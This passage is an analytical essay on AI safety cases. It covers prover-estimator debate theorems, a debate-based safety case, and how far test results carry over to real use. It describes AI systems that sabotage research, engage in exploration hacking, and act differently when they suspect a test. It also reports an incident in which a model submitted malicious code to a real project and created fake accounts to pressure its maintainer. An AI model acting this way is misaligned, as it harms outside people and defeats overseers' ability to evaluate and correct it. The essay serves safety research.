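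Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the honest debater does not have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

In a simplified version of the example, exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover says that 90% is too low for one of them, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover gains nothing on average from a flaw that it, like the estimator, cannot find.

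This protection also rules out some honest arguments. The main theorem requires an honest argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong, where ρ should be small. For the claim that a majority of many studies favour a drug, ρ is 4 when two-thirds of them do. For a proof with ten steps that must all be correct, ρ is 10, and longer proofs have a larger ρ.

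Without stability, honest arguments may lose and the method may be useless, but it does not become unsafe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments stable by voting over many pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the extra assumption that the evidence is sufficiently independent, which the debate does not check. Such independence should not be taken for granted, since Knight and Leveson found that 27 separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict.

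### What the debate theorem leaves unproved

The theorem shows that if the prover knows the answers to all the subclaims and its argument is stable, it can earn at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> on average by being honest, where d is the number of levels in the debate. It also shows that for every prover, some estimator of limited size keeps the prover's average reward to at most about 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup> times the fraction of questions it answers correctly. With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest prover can earn 1/256, while a prover that is right half the time can earn at most about 1/512. So if the prover and the estimator both play nearly as well as they can, the prover answers almost all questions correctly.

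The second half proves that a good estimator exists, but does not give a way to build one. The proof describes a procedure that improves the estimator step by step, but nobody could run it, because each step uses the true answers to the questions, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find. Rogaway similarly pointed out that a short program that prints a collision for the hash function SHA-256 exists, but nobody knows it. Not knowing the program helps the defender of a hash function, whereas the defender in a debate has to find the estimator through ordinary training.

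The theorem is also asymptotic. The estimator may need on the order of q2<sup>3q</sup>nd<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup> calls to the prover, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, n is the length of the question in bits, d is the number of levels and η is the permitted error in the reward. For a 200-bit question with six subclaims at each level, three levels and ρ = 4, η has to be about 0.00004 to guarantee that the prover is right at least 95% of the time. If the hidden constant is 1, the formula gives about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> calls. The full argument has only 216 final claims, so a person could check them all.

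A trained estimator might do well with far less computation. Like the loose reductions for lattice encryption, the theorem supports the design but does not guarantee that it works at a practical size.

The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the earlier main theorem. Its acknowledgements thank the Lean proof assistant for rejecting one author's incomplete understanding of previous versions.

### A safety case based on debate

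In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else a developer would have to show. They imagine an AI company that uses a somewhat superhuman system for its own research. One copy runs for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does one or two weeks' worth of human work and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The danger they examine most closely is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

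The argument has four main claims. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible. A system that plays this well rarely gives wrong answers. Its error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps debating its actions and retraining it. And the system cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The table sorts the main assumptions behind these claims.

| Assumption | Kind | Support so far |
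|---|---|---|
| A feasible training method can find a good estimator | Mathematical | A proof that one exists |
| Training reaches nearly the best possible play, without stopping at something worse | Empirical | A theorem about much simpler games |
| The system does not avoid strategies that training would reward | Empirical | Ideas for tests, but no reliable method |
| Human judges, and the AI that imitates them, make few systematic errors | Empirical | Possible trial debates |
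| Dividing a question into subclaims leads to true answers | Modelling | Theoretical arguments |
| Enough research questions have stable arguments | Modelling | None; the sketch leaves the space for evidence blank |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | Empirical | Expert analysis of possible attacks |
| The system is not extremely superhuman | Empirical | Assumed |

Exploration hacking is when a system avoids strategies that would be rewarded, such as making an effective counterargument, so that training cannot reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of protection against this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze the prover and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward then falls sharply, the pair had not reached the best possible play. If it does not fall, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, but both systems might still be avoiding effective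 strategies.

The assumption about subclaims can fail if a debater defines a word such as "safe" differently in different branches of the argument. A judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. Some older forms of debate catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate does not.

The last claim also depends on how errors are spread over time. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in each run, makes errors in 1% of them on average, and needs 30 errors in one run to sabotage a paper. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in five million. But a system that makes no errors in two runs and 30 in the third also has an average error rate of 1%. Retraining would come too late to stop the first such run. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors within a single run, or a check on each paper that does not rely on the average error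 rate.

Buhl and colleagues do not present the case as complete. They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

### Does behaviour in tests represent behaviour in use?

Most evidence about AI systems comes from tests, so it is useful only if a system behaves similarly outside them. An AI model can behave differently when it infers from its instructions and surroundings that someone may be testing it, whereas a hash function gives the same output whether or not a cryptanalyst is studying it.

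UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have believed this or acted on it, but at that rate much can depend on the assumption that it behaves the same way in tests as in normal use. Suppose a model does nothing wrong in 1,000 tests. If the tests represent normal use, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them and might behave differently when it has no suspicion, only the other 40 are good evidence. Those 40 support an upper limit of about 7% at the same confidence level, and only if they are typical of normal use.

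Choosing between the two limits requires knowing how much the suspicion changes behaviour. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this. The company did report that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. These percentages do not show whether the choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

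In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. AISI had given it a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

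Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then repeated the exercise in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of an alignment failure, even if the model seems to think nobody is real.

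That advice is sound because bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. A model that attacks people it believes are simulated may also mistake real people for simulated ones and attack them. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, since the suspicion may be the reason for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested.

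Designers can also make safety depend less on the assumption. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. A test network with no route to the internet protects outsiders even if a model mistakes them for simulations. The designer then has to assume that the isolation works, but engineers can test this assumption directly by trying to break the isolation.

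### How the evidence compares with cryptography

Cryptographers can define a break of SHA-256 precisely enough for a computer to recognise one, for example by hashing a claimed preimage and comparing the result with the target. There is no such check for the claim "this AI system will not cause serious harm". Buhl and colleagues define failure more narrowly, as a wrong answer to a research question, but the system is meant to answer questions for which people cannot check the answers.

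Some of the supporting assumptions could be tested by a public challenge. A developer could publish a trained prover and offer a prize for an estimator that greatly lowers the prover's reward. A winning entry would show that training had not reached the best possible play, and the developer could confirm this by running the debates. In Naor's terms, the assumption would be somewhat falsifiable, because checking an entry takes about as much work as using it.

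Outsiders rarely have that kind of access to the most capable models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, relies solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers kept their conclusions and expected later reviews to have different terms. Cryptanalysts need no permission to attack SHA-256, so a lack of published attacks is better evidence for SHA-256 than for an AI model.

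Researchers have also had little time to look for flaws in these assumptions, since prover-estimator debate dates from June 2025. With the earlier calculation's 30% initial doubt and discovery rate of 0.1 a year, 18 months without a discovery would lower the doubt only to 27%. Experiments on debate have mostly used one reading-comprehension dataset and simple protocols with few levels, so they have hardly tested the long arguments the theory is about.

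AI systems also change more quickly than cryptographic functions. SHA-256 has not changed since 2002, so an attack that failed in 2010 is still evidence about the function in use today. Developers replace AI models within months, and the debate safety case calls for retraining even while the system is in use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of successive models in which many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A test of last year's model may therefore be weak evidence about this year's.

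A proof checker, the rules of a debate and the isolation of a data centre can stay the same while the models change. Researchers can therefore spend years attacking them and build up a record of attempted attacks, as cryptographers have done. This makes it better to base the most important assumptions on these parts than on the models.

### Using an incomplete argument

Yudkowsky advises designers to make a system's safety independent of any guess about how fast it will improve. The debate case does not meet this standard, because it assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman and so cannot manipulate its own training. Buhl and colleagues also recognise that retraining the system during deployment could make it more capable, and that it could then commit sabotage with fewer bad actions than the developer calculated.

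Some uses depend less on guesses about a system's capabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of a debate. If people state the theorems themselves, the company does not need to know how capable the system is, because even a more intelligent system cannot get a false theorem past a correct checker.

For most research there is no such check, and an incomplete safety case can still help people decide what to do. The blank spaces in Buhl and colleagues' sketch show which evidence is missing. Buhl and colleagues also hope to combine debate with other arguments, such as those based on behavioural tests or studies of a model's internal workings, though a system that hides its abilities could defeat both debate training and behavioural tests.

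Developers may write a safety case only to justify a system they have already built, a flaw that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises in much work on alignment safety cases. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. An AI developer who did the same would start listing assumptions before training, while the list could still change the design.

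Doubt about an assumption limits what such a case can support. If the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the assumption about exploration hacking is false, and its failure could lead to disaster, the case cannot justify a claim that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. It might still justify letting the system do offline research, if people repeat the important experiments before relying on the results, but not letting it run a power grid, where one bad action could do great harm before anyone could retrain the system.
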